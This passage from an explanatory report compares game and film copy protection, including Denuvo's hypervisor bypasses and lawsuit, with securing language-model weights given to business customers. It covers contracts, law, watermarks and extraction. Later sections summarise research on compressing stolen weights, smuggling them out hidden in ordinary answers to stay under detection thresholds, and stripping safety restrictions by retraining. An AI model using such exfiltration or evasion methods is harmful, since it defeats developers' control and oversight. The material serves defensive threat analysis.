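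Irdeto's spokesman, Daniel Butschek, told TorrentFreak that users had to switch off three Windows protections: Virtualization-Based Security, Hypervisor-Enforced Code Integrity and driver signature enforcement. These features isolate sensitive parts of Windows and keep unapproved code out of the kernel. Without them, malicious software can take complete control of the computer much more easily. A flaw in the hypervisor itself could also give an intruder access that Windows could not detect.

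Irdeto had an interest in stressing these dangers, but people in the piracy community gave the same warnings. FitGirl, who distributes compressed copies of pirated games, at first refused to distribute copies that used the bypasses and wrote that no game was worth the possible damage. FitGirl began distributing them after the bypasses' developers removed the need to disable Secure Boot, and labelled each one. By the end of March, when the bypasses had been in wide use for only a few weeks, TorrentFreak knew of no major security incident linked to them.

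Those Windows features could have blocked the hypervisor, but they serve the computer's owner, who can switch them off, as with Secure Boot. Irdeto promised updated protection that would not slow games down and said it would not place its own software beneath Windows. HotHardware mentions possible countermeasures, such as looking for signs of a hypervisor or measuring how quickly the processor responds. It also mentions an unconfirmed report that some games would have to check in online every 14 days. Frequent online checks would inconvenience paying customers, especially those who play offline.

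Irdeto also turned to the courts, and on 14 September 2026 Denuvo's Austrian company sued an anonymous cracker called voices38 in a federal court in California over 26 games. Voices38 had not made the hypervisor bypass. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that voices38 removed Denuvo's checks in the traditional way, so players did not need to weaken their computers' security, and had released five games on a single day that month. Denuvo does not own the copyright in the games. It sued under a provision of US law that forbids circumventing digital locks and lets anyone harmed by the circumvention sue.

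Two weeks later, Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, reported that DenuvOwO, the group behind the hypervisor bypass, was closing. The lawsuit may have frightened the group, which was not the defendant, according to a source in the piracy community cited in Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands*. A leading piracy forum also removed its links to the group's releases. But the group had built its method from common open-source tools, and Tom's Hardware expected that others could repeat the work. Voices38 carried on, and another group, RUNE, completely removed Denuvo from Assassin's Creed Mirage. Its copy reportedly ran 15 per cent faster on average than the version sold to customers.

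By late November the lawsuit had not identified voices38. The court had allowed Denuvo to demand account records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs the games shop Steam. IT之家's *Denuvo 追查破解者 voices38 身份未果* (2026) reports that Discord found no email address, telephone number or network address for a deleted account, and that Reddit objected and supplied nothing. Valve handed over records for seven accounts, with billing and login details from countries including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Kazakhstan. Voices38 denied owning any of them. Denuvo asked the court for another 90 days, until 15 March 2027. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* reports that Denuvo planned to turn to email providers, internet companies and the cracker's cryptocurrency addresses.

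### What a publisher loses when protection fails early

William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina tried to measure what Denuvo's delay is worth. His *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* covers 86 protected games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

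Volckmann used the unpredictable timing of cracks to estimate the loss to piracy, as he explains in a passage quoted by TweakTown. If two games sell similarly for several weeks and one is then cracked, the later gap between their sales gives an estimate of the loss. Simply comparing cracked and uncracked games could mislead, because crackers may prefer popular games, which sell well anyway. Publishers rarely release weekly sales figures, so he estimated sales from the number of user reviews and players on Steam.

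Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports an average revenue loss of 19 per cent when the protection fails. A crack in the first week led to a loss of about 20 per cent, and one after six weeks to about 5 per cent. heise online's *Games* reports an average loss of 15 per cent and a median of 20 per cent for the first 12 weeks. In both accounts, the loss shrinks quickly with time. After 12 weeks, a crack made almost no difference because the games were earning little by then. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo at that point with minimal losses, and might gain customers who dislike it.

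For a game that would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it, these estimates imply a loss of $10 million from a crack in the first week and $2.5 million from one after six weeks. Protection that delayed the crack by six weeks would therefore save about $7.5 million, even though it eventually failed.

The percentages are less certain than they look. The ratio of reviews to sales differs between games and can change over a game's life. The timing of a crack may also depend on expected demand for the game, which would make it less random than the method requires. Every game in the sample used Denuvo, so the comparison doesn't measure how many customers refused to buy a game because it was protected. The sample also ends before the hypervisor bypass. If pirated copies now come out on the first day, the study's figure for early cracks is the relevant one, but some players may still buy a game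 rather than disable their computer's security to play it for free.

### One extractor supplies everyone

Sony BMG's discs, DVDs and Denuvo's games differ in their technology, but all of them went to large numbers of buyers. Biddle and colleagues argued in 2002 that this alone is enough to defeat copy protection in the long run. They used the word "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends, and made three assumptions:

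- If a work is widely distributed, some fraction of its users will have it in a form that they can copy.
- People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link these people to one another.

The users who can copy the work may be experts who have broken the protection, or may have obtained the work before it was protected. Once one of them shares a copy, other people can avoid the protection by finding and downloading that copy.

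With so many buyers, the first assumption is likely to hold, for the same reason that LLaMA was more likely to leak from many researchers than from a few. If a million people buy a film and each independently has a one in 100,000 chance of extracting and sharing it, a leak is almost certain. Protection would have to make extraction a hundred times less likely to reduce the chance of a leak to about 10 per cent.

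The damage from one extraction depends on how quickly copies spread. Biddle and colleagues reasoned that even sophisticated protection would be useless if a copy could instantly reach everyone who wanted it. If people could share only within small, isolated groups, each group would need its own extractor, so even weak protection would work well. Real networks lie between these extremes, and in 2002 films were still large enough to have some protection. A full 4.7 GB DVD would have taken nearly eight days to download over the 56-kilobit modems that most people then used. The researchers expected faster connections and cheaper storage to end this protection, as they since have.

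"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution", a 2002 paper, describes legal action as the strongest weapon against file sharing, especially where a network depends on a central service. Courts had effectively closed Napster, an early music-sharing service, because it kept a central index of the songs on its users' computers. The paper argues that the law probably could not reach people who exchanged files only with friends. Because friends belong to several groups, a popular work can still pass from one group to the next. A lawsuit by Denuvo, which makes copy protection for games, has had similar results so far. A forum took down its links and one group closed, but crackers whom nobody could identify continued to release games.

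The paper also argued that strong protection can reduce sales. A pirated song plays on any device, whereas a protected one comes with restrictions, so adding protection makes the paid version worse than the free one. Sony BMG's customers and the owners of slow games protected by Denuvo had this complaint. Volckmann's estimates suggest an exception before any pirated copy exists, when buyers have no free version to compare with the protected one. His advice to remove the protection after the first few months is consistent with the paper's argument.

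Biddle and colleagues saw more promise in fingerprinting, which leaves copying possible but puts a different hidden mark in each customer's copy. If a copy appears on a sharing network, the mark identifies the customer it came from. Only the publisher has to be able to read the marks, so players don't need to store a secret. However, people who obtain several customers' copies can compare or average them to damage the marks, and Biddle and colleagues knew of no case where a court had accepted such a mark as proof.

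They limited their argument to works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. They excluded military and industrial secrets, which usually go to far fewer recipients. They also thought that sellers to companies had less to fear, since most companies try to obey the law and police their own networks.

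## How far the copy-protection record applies to model weights

The exception that Biddle and colleagues made for industrial secrets fits a language model installed at ten banks, but not one on every new iPhone, which reaches as many strangers as a popular game. The table compares games and films with weights that a developer installs for business customers.

| | PC games | Films | Weights installed for business customers |
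|---|---|---|---|
| Number of recipients | Thousands to millions | Thousands to millions | A few companies at first, perhaps hundreds later |
| Value of one copy to the person who takes it | The price of a game | The price of a ticket or disc | Years of licence fees, or part of the cost of training a similar model |
| How fast the value falls | Mostly within 12 weeks | More slowly, since old films still sell | Commercial value falls when better models appear; any danger from misuse may last longer |
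| Does normal use reveal the work? | Partly: the player gets pictures and sound, but not the code | Yes | No, though the answers can train an imitation |
| Equipment needed to use a copy | A gaming computer | Almost any screen | From a good laptop to several data-centre accelerators |
| Can the owner identify and sue recipients? | Buyers often, crackers rarely | Seldom worth the cost | Yes for a named company, hardly at all for a state |

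The equipment needed to use a cracked game and a copied model differs less than it appears to. TechSpot describes a cracked copy of the game Doom: The Dark Ages as an 81 GB download that needs a powerful graphics processor. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 4 bits per weight, takes up 35 GB, less than half as much. Running it takes more memory than most gaming computers have, which deters casual users, but a company or a state can buy or rent suitable hardware.

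### Contracts and audits

A developer with ten business customers can negotiate a contract with each one. The contract can specify which machines may run the model, require logs, allow inspections and set compensation for a breach. A games publisher cannot negotiate with a million buyers, and it has even less power over the people who break its protection. Sobiraj (2026), in *Irdeto-Tochter Denuvo reicht Klage gegen voices38 ein*, expected that Denuvo would not even approach one forum where the cracker voices38 publishes, because of the forum's Russian domain and choice of hosting companies.

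Knowing the customer does not prevent copying, however. Mistral knew which companies had its model, and an employee of one of them still leaked it. An inspector can examine the registered server but cannot search every disk the customer owns, so audits are more likely to find indirect signs of copying, such as a server that went offline without explanation. The contract also does not bind an intruder who steals the weights from the customer, or a stranger who downloads them after a leak.

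### What the law protects

Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide written by lawyers at the US firm Sidley Austin, names trade secrets and contracts as the main protection for weights in the United States. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not generally know it, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The guide lists encryption, tiered access and monitoring among such measures. Interception software may therefore help a developer in court even if an administrator can defeat it, as evidence that the developer tried to keep the weights secret.

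Trade secret law does not forbid reverse engineering or independent development, so the developer needs a contract that bars the customer from reverse engineering the model. Trade secret protection also depends on secrecy, so the developer may lose it if a leak makes the weights generally known. The developer can still claim damages from the customer that broke the contract.

US law also forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools made for that purpose. Congress added this rule, Section 1201 of Title 17 of the US Code, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Denuvo is using it against voices38. The rule could apply to a host that disables a licence check to get at the weights, even if the host never shares the copy. Chambers notes that there are exemptions, including for good-faith security research and for reverse engineering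 to make programs work together.

The law covers locks on copyrighted works, and weights may not qualify. US copyright requires a human author, and Chambers considers copyright in weights unlikely because training produces them automatically. Chambers also reports that no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights by mid-2026. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) adds that even if weights met the authorship requirement, they would probably be excluded from copyright as functional.

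Whether copyright covers the weights also affects how a developer can enforce a licence. The owner of a copyrighted program can license it on certain conditions and sue for infringement if somebody breaks them. Without copyright in the weights, the developer may have only a claim for breach of contract, which it can generally bring only against the party that signed.

A developer could argue that its lock also protects the inference program, since human-written code can be copyrighted. A host might answer that it already had permission to run the program and took only the weights. It is not yet clear which argument would win. Denuvo avoids this problem because the games it protects are plainly copyrighted.

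European law might also protect weights through a special right for people who invest in making a database. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right could cover weights as a collection of numbers that a user can retrieve one by one. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* also discusses this question. One objection is that the right rewards investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database, whereas training creates the weights. Another is that a single weight means very little without the others. The United States has no equivalent right.

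### Watermarks that identify the customer

A recipient watermark is a pattern of small changes to a model's weights that differs for each customer. It is a form of the fingerprinting that Biddle and colleagues favoured. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested a watermark of this kind in one layer of a language model. The watermark held 128 bits, which recorded the time and place of origin. A developer could use those bits for a customer number instead.

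The method spreads each part of the message over many randomly chosen weights. It changes each chosen weight by

6σ / √R

where σ measures how widely the layer's weights vary and R is the number of weights that carry the signal. If R is one million, each change is 0.6 per cent of σ, far too small to notice. The owner knows the positions and directions of the changes and can add them up. A million changes add up to 6,000σ, while the ordinary variation among those weights adds up to only about 1,000σ, so the mark stands out. Someone who does not know the positions cannot do this sum.

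After Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens (pieces of text), less than 3 per cent of the stored bits had changed, and error correction recovered the whole message. Adding the mark takes about a tenth of a second on a data-centre accelerator, which is fast enough to give every customer a different one.

However, 1.2 million tokens is very little training. In the same study, the researchers used between 50 million and a billion tokens to repair models they had heavily compressed. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, such as comparing two customers' copies, and they assumed that other layers would behave like the one they marked. The result is good evidence that the mark survives light modification not intended to remove it, but only weak evidence that it would survive removal attempts by a thief who knows about it.

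The developer can read a mark in the weights only after obtaining the leaked file. This was easy with Mistral's leaked model, which carried a watermark, because anyone could download it. If a thief offers the model only through an online service, the developer can test it for secret answers of the kind that OML 1.0 builds into a model. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security" because the owner acts after the misuse. They consider it suitable for collecting payment, for example from a deposit the user has already made. They say that preventing harmful answers requires checking permission before the model responds. Neither kind of mark helps if a company or a state runs its copy privately and nobody outside sends it a question.

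### File size and compression

The large size of a language model's weight file helps the developer somewhat against an intruder who has to send the weights out through a monitored network, but not against a host that already has them on disk.

Compression weakens the advantage even against intruders. Brown and colleagues studied thieves who can tolerate slow decompression and retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of its size at 16 bits. After retraining, it scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original and about 25 per cent for guessing.

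A larger model, with 7 billion weights, lost much more, with its score falling from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits per weight. The researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as much text, so the test does not show whether larger models are harder to restore. The paper claims compression of up to 100 times, but the highest figures depend on how closely the compressed weights match the originals. The researchers did not fully test the largest models at those sizes.

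They also estimated how long an intruder would need to smuggle a model with 1.8 trillion weights out of a data centre by hiding it in ordinary answers. If users receive text and one image a day, the estimate is about 118 days for the full model and less than four days after 32-fold compression. At a 0.1 per cent daily risk of detection, compression cuts the chance of being caught before finishing from about 11 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The inputs are rough guesses, and the estimate explicitly excludes an insider who can plug in a portable drive.

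The same reduction would undermine a limit on outgoing data from a customer's server. At 1.15 bits per weight, the 140 GB file would shrink to about 10 GB. An attacker who had hijacked the server could then export it through 100 MB of logs a day in 100 days instead of 1,400. Brown and colleagues tried to train a model to resist compression, but made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress.

### What the model's answers reveal

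A film has to appear on a screen, where a camera can record it even if the player's encryption is perfect. A model can answer questions without revealing its weights, so hardware that kept the weights secret would protect them while customers used the model normally. This is probably the most important difference in the developer's favour, but it depends on the hardware preventing the machine's administrator from reading the weights.

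The nearest equivalent to filming a copy-protected movie off the screen is training another model on the original model's answers. In the cloud, the developer can limit the number of questions and look for suspicious patterns. A host that runs the model on its own hardware can question it continuously without having to send the questions outside. A limit built into the inference program helps only if the host cannot remove it.

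Cheng and colleagues prove that no protection scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers from the model. Real attackers have limits, and Brown and colleagues note that imitations usually perform significantly worse than the original. A customer that needs the best quality therefore still has a reason to keep paying, but the answers alone may be enough for a competitor that wants to improve its own weaker model.

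Under some conditions, a model's answers also reveal its actual weights. Brown and colleagues cite earlier researchers who recovered all the weights of a simple classifier through its online service, and others who recovered the exact final layer of a much larger language model. Recovering one layer is still very far from recovering the whole model. According to NC State's announcement of a 2025 paper by Kurian and Aysu, researchers are increasingly able to apply such attacks to networks with more layers.

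A licence can forbid the customer to train another model on the licensed model's answers. Copyright is unlikely to support this ban in the United States, because the answers probably do not count as works the developer authored, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. The developer would have to enforce the ban as a contract and show that the customer's new model learned from the developer's model.

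### One valuable copy

Other differences favour the attacker. Someone who cracks a game gets a product that costs perhaps $70, and often does the work for reputation or enjoyment. A copied model could save a company years of fees or give a state a capability it could not easily build, so one copy can justify the cost of a skilled team.

The damage may last longer too. A crack costs a games publisher little after 12 weeks, but a model that can help with serious crimes can still do so after its developer releases a better one. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safety restrictions. The developer may not have foreseen this danger because, as Shevlane pointed out, a technology's effects are hard to predict before release.

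A publisher can treat a few pirated copies as a normal business loss. A developer can do much the same if its model is commercially valuable but not dangerous. If the model is dangerous, one copy in the wrong hands may be unacceptable, even if every other customer keeps to the contract.

### When copying does not pay

A host that weighs costs against benefits has no reason to copy a model if

C + q × P > V

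where C is the cost of extraction, q is the chance that the developer discovers and proves the theft, P is the penalty, and V is the value of the copy to the host. Protective software and hardware raise C. Audits and watermarks raise q, while contracts and laws raise P. The figures in the next table are invented to show how the condition works.

| Invented figures | Small firm avoiding licence fees | State seeking the capability |
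|---|---|---|
| Value of the copy (V) | $800,000 | $500 million |
| Cost of extraction (C) | $300,000 | $5 million |
| Chance of discovery and proof (q) | 20% | 20% |
| Penalty (P) | $5 million | $50 million |
| C + q × P | $1.3 million | $15 million |
| Does copying pay? | No | Yes |

The small firm loses by copying if the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent. If somebody then publishes a tool that cuts the cost of extraction to $20,000, the firm still loses if the chance is above about 16 per cent. In this example, a credible threat of discovery deters copying more than the technical protection does, though the protection lets the developer audit less often.

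Even if discovery were certain, the total for the state would be only $55 million. To deter the state at the original risk of discovery, the developer would have to raise the cost of extraction above $490 million. The equipment for the physical attacks on server processors published in 2025 cost $1,000 or less. Skilled staff and preparation cost more, but they seem unlikely to close that gap. A developer whose threat model includes such a state would be safer keeping the weights off machines that the state can obtain.

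The host acts on the risk it believes it faces, which may differ from the real one. DenuvOwO closed after Denuvo sued voices38, but voices38 carried on. Sobiraj describes voices38's reaction to the lawsuit as very relaxed. The calculation of gain against risk is also different for a dishonest employee, who may value a copy of the weights much less than the company would but has to consider prison or the loss of a career. It does not apply to someone who releases weights on principle or out of enthusiasm, the motive Mistral's chief executive attributed to the employee who leaked its model.

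### The case made by sellers of protection

Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, also sells protection for AI models. Its *AI model protection to enable digital rights management* describes software that ties a model to particular processors, security chips, operating-system versions and software libraries. Licences can limit how long or how much a customer uses the model, and a restricted inference program runs only models approved for that machine. The model's owner can monitor licences and activations. Irdeto says its "anti-lift" technology stops a model from running on an unauthorised system even if somebody copies or reverse-engineers the file.

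Not all sellers claim to make theft impossible. IT Business Net's *Why AI Software Companies Can’t Afford to Skip Step Zero* (2026), an article that directs readers to the security company Thales, says several layers of protection together should make extraction "economically impractical". It recommends encrypting the model, making the surrounding code hard to read, and blocking debuggers. For models on customers' hardware, it also recommends signed licences and secure storage for keys. Because these measures slow the software, it advises developers to reserve the strongest for the weights and other valuable parts.

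Irdeto's Will Hickie made a similar argument in a talk reported in CDSA's *Irdeto* (2021). He said that systems that look for unusual behaviour can be beaten, because there is "always a way to get around things", but that they make an attack harder, so the attacker will probably choose an easier target. He also wanted watermarks that survive changes to a model and don't make it perform worse.

This reasoning suits many of the customers Irdeto has in mind, such as makers of medical devices, vehicles and video software. Their models are often specialised, and the likely thief is a competitor trying to save money and effort, more like the small firm in the example than the state. Sellers can also point to games publishers, who pay Denuvo to delay piracy.

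IT Business Net reports that 42 per cent of companies that have launched AI products earn nothing from them, and suggests that unprotected models are often the underlying weakness. The companies themselves mostly blame pricing or sales, and the article offers no evidence that theft caused the lack of revenue.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics point out that plaintext weights copied from memory by an administrator have no licence check and are not tied to a particular processor. Irdeto's claim about reverse-engineered files would therefore hold only if some protection remained in the plaintext weights, and published attacks on such schemes give reason for doubt.

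Another seller, PACE, makes an even stronger claim in *Fusion AI*, that its white-box encryption ensures sensitive data is "never exposed in memory or on disk". But white-box encryption hides the key, not the weights that the processor uses. A program could slow copying by decrypting the weights in small pieces and erasing each piece after use, but a patient administrator could still collect the pieces as they were decrypted.

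Revocation is harder at disconnected sites, which is where many customers most want local models. Microsoft warns that these sites cannot rely on live detection, policy updates or revocation, and must enforce the rules with what is already on the machine. Like the Weight Custody Manifest, Microsoft's guidance makes permission expire unless the machine provides fresh evidence, and it adds physical controls for what such evidence cannot show.

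Sceptics also doubt that success in protecting games or video is good evidence about weights. On its product page, Irdeto cites more than 55 years of experience in protecting digital assets. In September 2026, however, Notebookcheck reported that people had cracked six Denuvo-protected games in about 24 hours. Most of these games were well past their first weeks on sale, the period publishers pay Denuvo to protect, so the cracks do not prove that it had failed at that job. But they do show that a few skilled volunteers can eventually break its protection, which matters more for a model that would still be dangerous years later.

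Some of this caution also appears in ITEA's *AIDRM*, a European research project in which Irdeto is a partner. *AIDRM* says that AI has "no established equivalent of digital rights management", and that model owners currently lack the technical means to protect their intellectual property. The project plans to combine licences with trusted execution environments and attestation. This would address the sceptics' objection about administrators, but not the physical attacks on such hardware.
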